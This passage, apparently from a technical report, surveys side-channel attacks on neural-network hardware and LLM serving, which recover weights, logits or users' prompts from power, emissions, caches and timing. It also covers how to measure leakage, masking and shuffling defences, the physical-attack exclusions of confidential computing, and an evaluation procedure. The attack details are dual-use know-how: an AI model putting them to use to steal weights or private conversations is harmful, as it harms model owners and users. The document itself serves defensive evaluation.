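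Calculating the mutual information requires the true distribution of the signal for each secret value. The CESCA Lab at Radboud University points out that nobody knows this distribution, not even the chip's manufacturer. Evaluators can instead calculate perceived information, which measures how much an attacker would learn by using an estimated distribution. If the estimate misses part of the leak, the result is too low and the device looks safer than it is.

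### What an attack costs

The most direct way to measure leakage is to carry out the attack many times and record how often it works. *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks* (Standaert, Malkin and Yung, 2006) combines measures of information with measures of security such as success rate and guessing entropy. The success rate is the share of attacks in which the correct guess ranks first. Guessing entropy is the average rank of the correct guess, which shows how close the failed attacks came. Evaluators plot both against the number of traces.

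Success rate and average rank can order two attacks differently. Suppose one attack puts the correct byte first in nine runs out of ten and behind 200 wrong candidates in the tenth. Its success rate is 90% and its average rank, counted as the number of wrong candidates ahead of the correct byte, is 20. Another attack always puts the correct byte behind three wrong candidates, so its success rate is zero and its average rank is 3. If the attacker can check guesses, the second attack is better, because four attempts are always enough.

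Bronchain and Standaert show that a detection test can miss leakage even with many more traces than an attack needs. They attacked an AES program that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, had published with several countermeasures. In a preliminary assessment, ANSSI had found no dependence on the data in up to 100,000 traces. Bronchain and Standaert recovered the whole key with fewer than 2,000.

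The researchers read the source code and attacked each countermeasure separately. For example, the program processed its data in a random order, but the order leaked. An attack that ignored this leak needed about 20,000 traces, and one that used it needed 1,100. Both finished by searching through up to four billion remaining keys. Without the search, the better attack needed 3,000 traces, so extra computing time can reduce the number of measurements needed.

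The comparison with the 100,000 clean traces is not exact. Bronchain and Standaert used a different measurement setup and a different microcontroller, though one with the same type of processor core. They also recorded 500,000 traces with known secrets for profiling, which the figure of 2,000 excludes. Still, traces from the target are often harder to get than profiling traces.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

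An evaluator who skips detection tests and instead trains a neural network on the traces can wrongly conclude that a device is safe because the network can't find the key. In *How to Fool a Black Box Machine Learning Based Side-Channel Security Evaluation*, Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Bronchain and colleagues designed a device that leads to this mistake, using a trick they call cheating labels.

Their chip runs two copies of AES at the same time. One uses the real key $k$ and has a countermeasure that hides it from simple attacks. The other is unprotected and uses a decoy key, $k \oplus \delta$, where $\delta$ is a constant that differs between devices. The evaluator knows $k$ on the profiling device but does not know that the decoy exists.

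During training, the network finds that the strongest signal in the traces predicts the labels perfectly well, because on that device the decoy always differs from the real key by the same constant, $\delta_1$. It learns to read the decoy's signal and has little reason to look for the weaker one. On the target device, the constant is $\delta_2$, and the attack settles on the wrong key:

$$k \oplus \delta_1 \oplus \delta_2$$

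In simulations with up to 30,000 attack traces, neither a neural network nor a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) recovered the correct key byte. An evaluator who knew about the countermeasure recovered it easily with a simple method that uses only the variance of the signal.

Measurements on a real FPGA gave the same result at a noisy point in the trace. At a cleaner point, the machine-learning attacks got closer to the correct byte but didn't reach it. Training on several devices also helps. In the simulations, profiles from ten devices with different constants lowered the correct byte's average rank to about 70, and the attacks succeeded when the profiles covered all 256 possible constants.

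Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat artificial, since few manufacturers would build a second cipher just to fool a laboratory. They think it could become realistic if companies designed products to pass black-box tests. Even without bad intentions, any strong signal that happens to track the secret on the profiling device but not on others could mislead a classifier in the same way.

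### Testing on one device

A successful attack can also mislead an evaluator if the profiling traces and the test traces come from the same device. Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured this effect in *Mind the Portability* in 2020, using four copies of an 8-bit microcontroller running AES. They trained several types of classifier on up to 40,000 traces from one copy, then counted how many traces from the target the best classifiers needed to recover a key byte.

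| Target | Traces needed by the best attacks |
|---|---|
| Same device, same key | 3 |
| Same device, different key | 3 |
| Different device, same key | 7 or more |
| Different device, different key | Just over 60 |

According to Bhasin and colleagues, the last row describes a real attack and the first describes most published experiments. They chose an old type of chip that varies little from copy to copy, so the gap between the two rows could be wider on modern hardware. They also cite an attack on wireless keyboards that worked every time on the keyboard used for profiling but only 28% of the time on another.

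The classifiers failed because they learned peculiarities of the training device. When the team checked a classifier on traces from that device, it seemed to keep improving as training went on, but the extra training barely improved its performance on traces from another device.

A single-device test therefore exaggerates what a careless attacker can do. But a poor result on a second device doesn't show that the target is safe, because a better-prepared attacker can buy more copies to train on. When Bhasin and colleagues trained on two devices and attacked a third, one attack that had needed more than 20 traces needed only two. The improvement was smaller in one of their three experiments. Training on several recordings also helped when the team removed an electromagnetic probe and put it back in nearly the same place.

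Many attacks on neural networks have not yet been tested on a device other than the one used to develop them. The word classifier that Alhalawani and colleagues trained, for example, may do much worse on a second Raspberry Pi.

### Measures that suit neural networks

The usual measures of attack effort assume a short secret that is useless unless every bit is right. Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of recovering each byte of a key or each weight of a network. It would recover a whole 16-byte key about 85% of the time. It would practically never recover all 279,000 weights of the largest fully connected network in *CSI NN*, so its success rate would be practically zero, although it would get about 276,000 weights right.

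The rank of a weight can be just as misleading, because a guess close to the true value still counts as a failure. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, an error in the last bit changes the value by about one part in eight million or less, while adding one to the exponent doubles it. The exponent, which Mikulec and colleagues targeted, is therefore much more useful to someone stealing the model than most of the other bits.

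The share of weights recovered does not reflect how much each weight matters. Removing a weight close to zero may change nothing, but an error in an early layer can spoil the recovery of every later layer.

It would make more sense to measure what the attacker can do with the result, and to compare it with what the same attacker could do without the side channel:

| What the attacker wants | Possible measure | Comparison without the side channel |
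|---|---|---|
| A working copy of the model | Share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree | A copy trained on the same number of queries |
| Adversarial examples | Share of examples made with the copy that fool the original | Examples made with that trained copy |
| A user's photograph or prompt | Share of the private details recovered from one run | Guesses based on the likely topic |
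| Proof that a record was in the training data | Members found at a fixed, low false-positive rate | An attack that uses only the model's answers |

For a model $f$ and a copy $g$, agreement on $m$ test inputs is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Coqueret and colleagues already report it for their copied networks. A plot of agreement against the number of traces would show how much each additional measurement is worth. If a copy trained on queries alone agrees with the original on 85% of inputs and the traces raise this to 90%, the side channel has removed a third of the disagreements.

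The choice of test inputs also matters. An evaluator worried about adversarial examples should include inputs near the boundary between classes or test directly whether the examples transfer.

#### When the input is the secret

The input in a cipher test is often public, and the evaluator varies it only to find steps that might reveal the key. A neural network's input may itself be private, such as a medical scan. If the signal differs between a fixed scan and random ones, it depends on private data, even if nobody can recover a weight. To test whether the weights leak, the evaluator should vary the weights, as Horvath and colleagues did with a language model on a graphics card. A network could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

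The number of traces from the target is also a poor measure for attacks that recover inputs, because a user may submit a photograph or question only once. An evaluator can instead allow one trace from the target and plot success against the number of profiling traces. Alhalawani and colleagues lost little accuracy when they cut the profiling set to 250 traces per word, which suggests that the effort of profiling wouldn't stop many attackers in that setting.

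For prompts, an evaluator could list the private details in advance, such as a diagnosis, a name or a sum of money, and count how many the attack recovers. Similarity scores are less useful because they also reward an attack for getting the common parts of a sentence right. Let $R$ be the share of details recovered with the signal and $R_0$ the share recovered by an attacker who knows only the subject and the usual form of the prompts. The contribution of the side channel is then

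$$\frac{R - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

To measure leakage, an evaluator needs to compare an attack's recovery rate with the rate achieved by guessing from the subject alone. If an attack recovers 70% of the details and guessing recovers 40%, the signal has supplied half of the details that guessing missed. If guessing recovers 65%, the signal has supplied only a seventh of them. When the aim is to pick out a rare topic from many conversations, the evaluator also needs the false-positive rate, measured on enough ordinary conversations to make a low figure credible.

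## Countermeasures and what they leave exposed

A defence against side channels can make the signal independent of the secret, make recordings of the signal harder to use, or keep the observer away from it. Masking removes the dependence on the secret. It has kept most of a small network below the leakage threshold with up to two million traces, but it required several times the usual circuitry. Shuffling and random delays add much less overhead and mainly raise the number of measurements an attacker needs. In the cloud, the main commercial protection is confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data in memory. Vendors exclude physical attacks from its guarantees, and in 2025 researchers carried one out with less than $1,000 of equipment.

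### Masking one multiplication

Masking splits each secret value into random shares so that no single intermediate value reveals it. Suppose a chip has to multiply an input $x$ by a weight $w$. For each run, it draws a fresh random number $r$, splits $x$ into $r$ and $x - r$, multiplies each share by the weight and adds the results:

$$w r + w(x - r) = w x$$

The arithmetic has to wrap around at some number, as it does in a chip's registers. In an 8-bit register, 255 + 1 gives 0. If every value of $r$ from 0 to 255 is equally likely, so is every value of $x - r$, whatever $x$ is, and neither share alone reveals anything about the input. With a weight of 3 and an input of 5, two runs might look like this:

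| $r$ | $x - r$ | $3r$ | $3(x - r)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 61 | 88 | 183 | 15 |
| 17 | 244 | 51 | 220 | 15 |

An attacker who knows the input can no longer predict either product, so ordinary correlation analysis fails. The sum is unmasked, however, so a careful design keeps the shares apart for as many steps as it can. In a linear layer this is easy, because the chip can run the whole layer once for each share:

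$$\sum_i w_i x_i = \sum_i w_i r_i + \sum_i w_i (x_i - r_i)$$

The cost is twice as many multiplications and a supply of random numbers.

This version protects the input but not the weight. The chip still handles $w$ in the clear on every run, so an attacker who has profiled a copy of the device may learn to recognise it. The products also leak information about the weight, since a zero weight always produces zeros and an even weight always produces even numbers. To hide the weight as well, the chip has to split both values into shares and multiply every share of one by every share of the other, which takes four multiplications with two shares each and nine with three.

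### Why activation functions cost more

A chip can't compute an activation function by applying it to each share separately. If $x$ is 5 and $r$ is 8, the shares $r$ and $x - r$ are 8 and −3. ReLU turns them into 8 and 0, which add up to 8 instead of 5. The function depends on the sign of $x$, which can't be determined from either share alone.

Boolean masking makes the sign easier to handle. It splits a number $x$ into two shares such that $x = x_1 \oplus x_2$, so the sign bit of $x$ is the exclusive-or of the shares' sign bits. Addition then requires more computation, because each carry depends on bits from both shares. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, describe designs that use additive shares for the sums and convert them to Boolean shares for every activation function. They warn that the overhead of these conversions may become prohibitive in large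 networks with many layers.

The first masked design, *MaskedNet* (2019), masked all three operations in its network: the sums, the activation function and the search for the largest output. Its additive shares leaked the sign bit because they wrap around, while a network's ordinary sums don't. The designers had to balance the power consumption of the leaking step separately. *BoMaNet* (2020) used Boolean shares throughout. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues replaced BoMaNet's 100-cycle masked adder with one that takes 31 clock cycles.

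### What masked networks cost

The table compares each design with an unprotected version of the same network. The first three are binarised networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1, so they need no real multiplication. The last is Lee and colleagues' three-share design.

| Design | Circuitry | Time or energy |
|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* | 2.7× the logic, 1.7× the registers | 2× the time |
| *BoMaNet* | 5.9× | 3.5% more time |
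| Dubey and colleagues | 5.5× (4.7× the logic alone) | 3% more time |
| Three shares, weights restricted to powers of two | 1.64× | 5.5× the energy |

The small increases in time are measured against a slow baseline. Dubey and colleagues' unprotected network performs its additions sequentially and takes 2.85 million cycles to classify one small image. They calculate that a parallel unprotected design is 68 times better on the product of circuit area and time.

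The last row shows how much changing the model can reduce the overhead of masking. With ordinary multipliers, three-share masking increased the accelerator's energy use by a factor of 37.9. Restricting the weights to powers of two turns each multiplication into a bit shift, which is easy to mask. Lee and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy on tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats, but these are much simpler than generating text.

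Dubey and colleagues tested their masked hidden layers with up to two million traces and found no leak in the average signal. By Whitnall and Oswald's formula, that many traces would reliably reveal a difference of about 0.009 standard deviations or more, so smaller leaks could remain. The test did find a leak in the first layer, because the chip loads the image's pixels unmasked. The team doesn't count this as a failure, since their goal was to protect the weights and they excluded the privacy of inputs. A hospital that wanted to protect its patients' scans would need a different design.

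Splitting values into two shares also leaves a second-order leak, which doesn't appear in the average trace but can be exploited by combining information about both shares. Dubey and colleagues found this leak in a single type of masked gate with 500,000 traces, after putting 32 copies of the gate on the chip to strengthen the signal. They argue that resisting a few million traces is enough, because other attackers can copy similar networks with around a million ordinary queries. This argument is reasonable for a device that returns detailed scores, but less convincing for one that returns only a label or nothing, because the physical attack may then be the only practical one.

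Later designs reduced the overhead. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), a design built around wrap-around arithmetic used 34.2% fewer registers and 42.6% less logic than earlier protected versions, and it passed tests with up to a million traces. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers later broke this design by exploiting changes in power consumption caused by heat.

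### Shuffling the multiplications

Shuffling performs the same multiplications in a new random order on every run. If a neuron has $N$ multiplications, the one the attacker wants occurs at a given moment in only $1/N$ of the traces, and its correlation with the signal at that moment falls by about a factor of $N$. The attacker then needs about $N^2$ times as many traces, or 10,000 times as many for 100 multiplications. Dubey and colleagues also give a factor of $N^2$ for shuffling neurons.

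The attacker can recover some of this loss by adding up the signal over all $N$ positions. The total always includes the target once, plus noise from the other positions. The correlation then falls by a factor of only about $\sqrt{N}$, so the attacker needs about $N$ times as many traces.

Puškáč and colleagues tested shuffling on a small network running on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. Without shuffling, correlation analysis recovered a weight from a few hundred traces. With the neuron's seven multiplications shuffled, it failed to recover the weight even from 50,000 traces. The $N^2$ rule predicts that shuffling would multiply the number of traces needed by only 49, to roughly 15,000 if the original attack needed 300. The other six multiplications may have added variation of their own, but a better attack might need far fewer traces. The number of layers and neurons remained visible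 in the traces. The attack also still found the weight's sign, and the team thinks this was because most of the other values were positive.

Shuffling a network's multiplications can leak their random order. Earlier software used the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which picks each position by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder. Other researchers showed that the power trace of that division reveals the position, so an attacker can put the multiplications back in order. Puškáč and colleagues masked this step. Their protected network took 4% to 10% longer to run than the unprotected one, so shuffling slows a network far less than masking all of it.

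### Random delays, noise and shielding

Adding a random delay to each activation function stops traces from lining up. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) proposed the method, and *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* reports an overhead of 2.8% to 11% for one layer of 4,096 neurons. The four researchers who proposed it were part of the group that showed how to defeat it in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues, 2026). The added delays made ReLU, sigmoid and tanh indistinguishable by eye, but their average times still differed, at 10.0, 12.4 and 14.5 microseconds, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 microseconds each. A template attack identified the function after about 2,000 measurements.

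The published averages suggest that far fewer measurements would be enough. If the times follow the Gaussian distributions in the templates, each measurement of a sigmoid adds about 0.14 to the log-likelihood of sigmoid relative to ReLU, so about 32 measurements give odds of 100 to 1 in favor of sigmoid.

Artificial noise and metal shielding both force the attacker to collect more traces. Doubling the noise or halving the signal quadruples the number needed. Mohammadi and colleagues list higher power consumption as the main drawback of noise, and expense and the space required as the drawbacks of shielding.

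All of these defences leave the signal dependent on the secret data, so an attacker can overcome them by collecting more traces. Random padding of a chatbot's packets has the same weakness, and the Anderson–Darling test that Mikulec and colleagues proposed appeared to detect a leak in a shuffled network. A defence that raises the number of traces an attack needs from one to a hundred could still protect a user's question, because the chip may process it only once. The same defence barely slows an attacker trying to steal the weights, who can keep recording runs that use them.

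### Constant-time inference

Constant-time code performs the same sequence of instructions regardless of the data. Tyvodar and colleagues replaced the branches in activation functions ("if $x$ is positive, do this") with arithmetic that computes both results and selects one with a mask of 32 ones or 32 zeros. They also replaced the library's tanh with $x$ times a ratio of two polynomials in $x^2$, which always takes the same number of steps, and used it to build the sigmoid, GELU and Swish functions. They padded ReLU with dummy arithmetic to match them.

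| Function | Average cycles before | Cycles after |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 108 |
| GELU | 103 | 108 |
| tanh | 157 | 108 |
| Sigmoid | 161 | 108 |
| Swish | 174 | 108 |

Three of the five activation functions became faster, because the general-purpose library had been slower than necessary. The approximations were never off by more than about 0.001. ReLU became 12 times slower, but only because the team wanted all five functions to take the same time. A designer who doesn't need to hide which function the network uses can keep a fast ReLU, since the compiler had already produced a version with no branch. The protection depends on the compiler, and optimising the whole program may put branches back.

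These figures cover single functions. Making a whole model run in constant time means giving up the shortcuts that make efficient models efficient:

- A chip that never skips zeros loses the time it would have saved. On the Intel unit that Dizani and colleagues measured, multiplications with half their operands zero would take about 18% longer.
- A network without early exits runs every layer on every input, however easy.
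- A mixture-of-experts model would have to run every expert for every token. For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which uses six of 64 experts in each layer, that means nearly 11 times as many expert calculations.
- A server without prefix caching processes every prompt from the start. Separate caches for each customer are a cheaper fix, because customers can still reuse their own earlier prompts.

Constant-time execution may add almost no overhead for a plain network on a dedicated accelerator. Lee and colleagues point out that such chips follow a fixed schedule and have a ReLU circuit that always takes the same number of cycles.

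Constant time doesn't mean constant power. Coqueret and colleagues read the state of individual neurons from the emissions of X-Cube-AI, a package for running networks on microcontrollers, even though its ReLU is constant-time. The function computes

$$a = \big(\sim(z \gg 31)\big)\ \&\ z$$

where $z$ is a 32-bit number, $\gg 31$ fills the register with copies of its sign bit, $\sim$ flips every bit and $\&$ keeps the bits that are 1 in both numbers. If $z$ is negative, the flipped mask is 32 zeros, and otherwise it is 32 ones. The Hamming weight of that intermediate value is therefore 0 or 32, which is the largest difference a 32-bit register can produce. Tyvodar and colleagues select their results with the same kind of mask, and they didn't study power or electromagnetic emissions in the same depth as timing.

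### Isolating caches and meters

Cache attacks need the attacker and the victim to share a resource, so a server can stop them by separating the two. Mohammadi and colleagues describe two hardware methods. Partitioning gives each program its own part of the cache, which prevents Prime+Probe because the victim can no longer evict the attacker's data, but it leaves every program with less cache. Remapping keeps changing which addresses go to which part of the cache, so the attacker can't work out what an eviction means, but it causes a moderate slowdown.

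Neither method is enough to stop Flush+Reload if both programs can still read the same cached copy of a file. Giving each program its own copy of the model and its libraries removes that channel but uses more memory. Programs can also add decoy reads or monitor the processor's event counters for signs of an attack. Mohammadi and colleagues note that most detection work has dealt with ciphers.

Partitioning caches leaves other shared parts of the processor exposed. GATEBLEED measures whether the matrix unit is powered on, so partitioning the cache would not affect it. Reserving each processor core for one customer at a time would prevent an attacker from using the victim's core at the same time as the victim. Blocking access to power meters prevents direct readings but not attacks such as Hertzbleed, which work through changes in clock speed.

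### What confidential computing covers

In a cloud service, the company that owns the server can normally read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected region of the hardware designed to prevent this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes its two main protections. The hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the host's software never has. It also provides attestation, a signed report of the software that is running, so the customer can check the machine before sending it any data.

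Nvidia extends the protected region to its GPUs and encrypts the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. This protects prompts, replies and weights against a dishonest administrator or a compromised operating system.

Encryption doesn't hide how the computation behaves. It leaves packet sizes and response times unchanged, and the chip's power draw still depends on the data because the chip has to decrypt it before computing with it. Memory encryption alone also leaves addresses visible to anyone who can watch the memory bus. An accelerator writes one layer's results to memory and then reads them back for the next, and this access pattern reveals where each layer ends. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on encrypted memory that reduced the possible architectures of AlexNet, an early image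 classifier, to 24. Oblivious RAM, a general method for hiding access patterns, would prevent this but slows memory considerably. Lee and colleagues describe lighter defences that shuffle accesses around layer boundaries or add dummy requests, but these lack the same theoretical guarantee.

### What the vendors exclude

Vendors leave many physical attacks outside their guarantees. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, lists tapping the memory bus, disturbing the supply voltage and opening the chip among the attacks that the customer must trust the host not to attempt. The host usually also runs the server's software, which the design explicitly treats as untrusted, so the customer has to trust the same company with the hardware but not with the software. The guide's examples are all invasive, but a host can also log the power draw of its own servers without touching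 the chip.

Nvidia's exclusions are similar. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) assumes that attackers can read and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU but excludes attacks that open the package to probe its internal wiring or memory. Systems built on this hardware inherit such limits. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for proving facts about large models and how an operator runs them, also excludes attacks on the memory bus.

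In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that falls under these exclusions. They used a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots to recover secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). With stolen attestation keys, the team could make an AI workload appear to have Nvidia's protection while it ran with none.

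The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the key changes, so an observer can recognise repeats. Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, exploited the same property. An Intel design for consumer processors had resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write. Fixing current servers requires new hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but announces no mitigation, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. SC Media reported that Intel didn't plan one either.

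*TEE Anchor* notes that a guarded data centre offers better resistance, since the attacker has to install a device in the server. This protects the data on that server but helps less with attestation, because an attacker could extract a key from a server in their own laboratory and use it to pose as a trustworthy host. A customer who checks only the signed report can't tell where the machine is, so they need separate evidence of who controls it.

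### Protecting only the most revealing steps

The overhead of masking every operation of a large language model looks too high to be practical. In the measured designs, masking multiplied the circuitry or the energy use several times for networks far simpler than a chatbot, and Lee and colleagues caution against assuming that their overheads and optimisations would carry over to larger models with floating-point arithmetic. Masking the linear layers alone would at least double their multiplications. Few operators would accept that overhead on every reply, since nobody has yet extracted a large model's weights from its emissions.

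Protecting a single step is more affordable. Alhalawani and colleagues found the clearest token-dependent leak in Llama 3.2 1B's final projection, where the model multiplies its hidden state $h$ by the public matrix $W$. They suggest shielding, randomising the order of the calculations and masking this step, but they tested none of these. Masking it would mean computing

$$W h = W r + W(h - r)$$

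for a fresh random $r$. Because the projection accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the model's multiplications per token, doubling it would add about that much work. This is a minimum. The model stores $h$ as 8-bit integers, for which the processor has fast instructions, but the shares have to be as wide as the sums they produce and couldn't use those instructions in the same way.

Shuffling would add less overhead but may protect less here. Every row of $W$ multiplies the same hidden state $h$, so processing the rows in random order still exposes $h$ to the probe 128,256 times. Shuffling the 2,048 products within each row would disrupt the signal more.

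Masking the projection also leaves the steps on either side of it exposed. The layers before it compute $h$, and if they do so without masking, an attacker can profile them instead. After the projection, the program has to compare the logits to choose a token. Coqueret and Sentieys recovered the scores of their image classifier from a similar comparison. For a classifier with ten classes, masking that comparison would add little to the total computation and would block the attack on the scores. It would not protect the user's photograph, which leaked mainly in the first layer in experiments by Liu and colleagues, or the weights, which can leak in every layer.

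The MACPruning defence shows how selective protection can fail. It randomly skips some of the less important pixels in a network's first layer, which misaligns the power traces with little loss of accuracy. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the first eight weights of each neuron in that layer. The team built their own version of the defence because the original code wasn't public. The program took a different path for important pixels, less important ones and skipped ones, and each path had a recognisable shape in the power trace. By sorting the operations before running the usual analysis, the team recovered 96% of the important weights they targeted. They argue that removing the branches wouldn't make the design secure, because the program would still always process the important pixels and only sometimes process the others.

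## Bringing physical observables into security evaluations

Standards for cryptographic devices include tests for side channels. Guidance for AI covers them much less, and two recent European documents list security measures without mentioning side channels. An evaluator can fill this gap by working out who could measure a system and then testing what that person could learn. The right tests depend on the product, and a hospital device and a cloud chatbot need almost entirely different ones. Inspectors may also be able to use side-channel signals to check what work a GPU is doing.

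### Standards for cryptographic devices

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), better known as FIPS 140-3, applies to the cryptographic products that US federal agencies use to protect sensitive information. It differs from the 2001 version mainly by adding requirements on non-invasive attacks, in which an attacker measures a product without opening or altering it. Independent laboratories test the products, which can qualify at four levels of security.

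FIPS 140-3 follows the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) sets out the side-channel tests for that standard's two highest levels. The laboratory tests the product at its defined boundary, using the inputs and outputs available there. Schaffer's *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (2020) allows the US programme to substitute its own tests, but Saarinen, of PQShield, expected it to use the ISO/IEC tests at those levels. The ISO/IEC tests derive from TVLA, so they share its blind spots.

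NIST warns that conforming to FIPS 140-3 isn't enough to make a product secure. The operator still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The stated goal is to make any attack require more resources than the attacker could gain, which is more realistic than promising that no attack exists.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, has a method for estimating the effort an attack requires. Evaluators assign points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product, and access to it that the attacker needs. The total gives the attack potential, and a product earns a high rating by resisting attackers with high potential. For smart cards, evaluators score developing an attack separately from repeating it. This distinction would suit profiled attacks on AI devices, where most of the work is in the profiling.

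### Guidance for AI

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is inconsistent about side channels. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues list six capabilities that attackers of predictive models may have, such as control of the training data, access to the source code and the ability to send queries, but they leave out the ability to measure the machine. Yet they later give side channels as one of three ways to extract a model, with *CSI NN* as an example. An evaluator who builds a threat model from the list of capabilities would therefore miss this attack. On defence, the document briefly suggests more robust architectures and warns that well-resourced attackers can get around such measures.

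The research organisation RAND covers physical attackers more fully in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a leading model's weights, including side channels. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts and on existing catalogues, including MITRE's ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. It also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, Level 4 most operations by leading state agencies, and Level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations.

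Emissions first appear in the summary of Level 4, which calls for protecting the place where the weights are stored against "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". TEMPEST is the traditional name for spying on equipment through its emissions. Level 4 also bans devices near the hardware and uses confidential computing where available. RAND generally puts a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack, so the placement suggests that the experts considered emissions attacks mainly a tool of states. That judgement applies to a guarded data centre but not to a device that anyone can buy.

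ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, doesn't mention side channels. Its closest provision recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data. Developers could do this without measuring the device. The standard also requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their systems, a duty broad enough to include physical threats. If developers find a threat they can't fix, such as a device leaking patients' data through its emissions, they must tell the operator, who must tell the users.

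The security measures in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, don't name side channels either, but some would help against them. Companies that sign the code agree to use confidential computing "as appropriate", restrict physical access to data centres and inspect the sites for unauthorised devices. They also agree to limit how fast data can leave the interfaces to the weights, which doesn't address emissions. The code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies can show compliance with the law in other ways and that enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

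RAND's security levels and the code's list both focus on keeping a company's model weights secret. Most side-channel attacks that researchers have demonstrated on large language models recover users' conversations instead. Data-protection law may require companies to protect those conversations, but a company could meet every item on the code's list and still stream replies in packets that reveal their topic.

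### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluation that includes physical observables could follow seven steps:

1. Fix the boundary of the system. Decide which chips, cables, programs and network links belong to it, and list everything that crosses the boundary, including heat, current, radio emissions and the timing of replies.
2. List the secrets and estimate what each is worth, to whom and for how long. Note how often the system processes each one, because this limits how many traces an observer can collect.
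3. List the observers, including those with permission to be there.
4. For each observer, write down which signals they can measure, whether they can choose the inputs and whether they can buy a copy of the system to practise on.
5. Test whether each of those signals depends on each secret.
6. Try to recover the secrets from the signals that do, and from any others that an expert considers promising.
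7. Report how much effort recovery took and what risk remains.

Evaluators define the observers before designing the tests because the number of traces a test needs depends on who is observing. An owner who can run a device for months might record 100 million traces of the same weights, while a visitor who hides a probe under it for an afternoon gets one trace of each patient's record. An evaluator who records 10,000 traces without deciding which observer matters will learn little about the risk from either.

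The table lists five common observers, with an example of what researchers have achieved from each position.

| Observer | What they can measure | Main limits | What researchers have recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Response times, and how their own replies arrive | Query limits, network delays, other traffic | Whether another customer recently sent the same long prompt |
| Network eavesdropper | Packet sizes and times | One recording per conversation, no choice of prompt | Topics and parts of replies |
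| Co-tenant | Cache activity, timing of shared circuits, sometimes power meters | Must run on the same machine, often on the same core | Most of a local model's reply |
| Device owner | Supply current, electromagnetic field, timing | Time, skill and equipment | Whole small networks, a classifier's hidden logits |
| Insider at the host | Server power, the memory bus, and everything a co-tenant can measure | Guards, logs and colleagues | Keys that sign attestation reports |

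One person can hold several of these positions. For example, a cloud provider's technician may also be a customer and could send chosen prompts while measuring the server that processes them. An evaluator who tests each position separately would miss this combination.

Steps 5 and 6 serve different purposes, so neither replaces the other. The recovery attempt should use at least two copies of a device, one for profiling and one as the target.

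#### Reporting effort

An attacker's costs fall into two parts. Developing the attack costs a fixed amount $F$, and each target costs a further amount $c$ for access and measurement. If the attack succeeds with probability $p$ and each secret is worth $v$ to the attacker, attacking $n$ targets pays off when

$$n\,(p v - c) > F$$

Suppose development costs $20,000, each target costs $200, the attack works 30% of the time and each secret is worth $1,000. The attacker gains $100 per target on average and needs more than 200 targets to make a profit. If a better classifier doubles the success rate, the average gain rises to $400 per target and the attacker needs more than 50 targets.

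A report that gives only the total cost of one successful attack hides this difference. RAND similarly points out that states maintain and reuse their tools, so another attack costs them much less than the first. For a state that has already paid for development, $F$ is close to zero. The formula also leaves out people who don't attack for profit, such as a stalker who wants one person's medical history.

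#### Rewriting a security claim

"Robust to black-box attack" is a common kind of claim, but it doesn't tell a buyer who might be able to attack the system. Suppose a manufacturer makes this claim for an image classifier that hides its scores, and an evaluator then tests the device. The report might say:

*An attacker who owns the device, holds a probe over its processor and has recorded 500,000 profiling traces on another unit can recover all ten logits from 20 traces. The attack succeeded on 45 of 50 images.*

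This version specifies the observer, the signal and the number of traces, and gives a success rate that another laboratory can check. It also shows the manufacturer what to change. Shuffling might raise the number of traces needed from 20 to 2,000, and masking the last step might stop this attack altogether.

A claim that a device passed needs just as much detail:

*We recorded 378,000 traces of the supply current, half with a fixed image and half with random ones, and found no difference in the average signal. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations would have had a 95% chance of detection at any one moment.*

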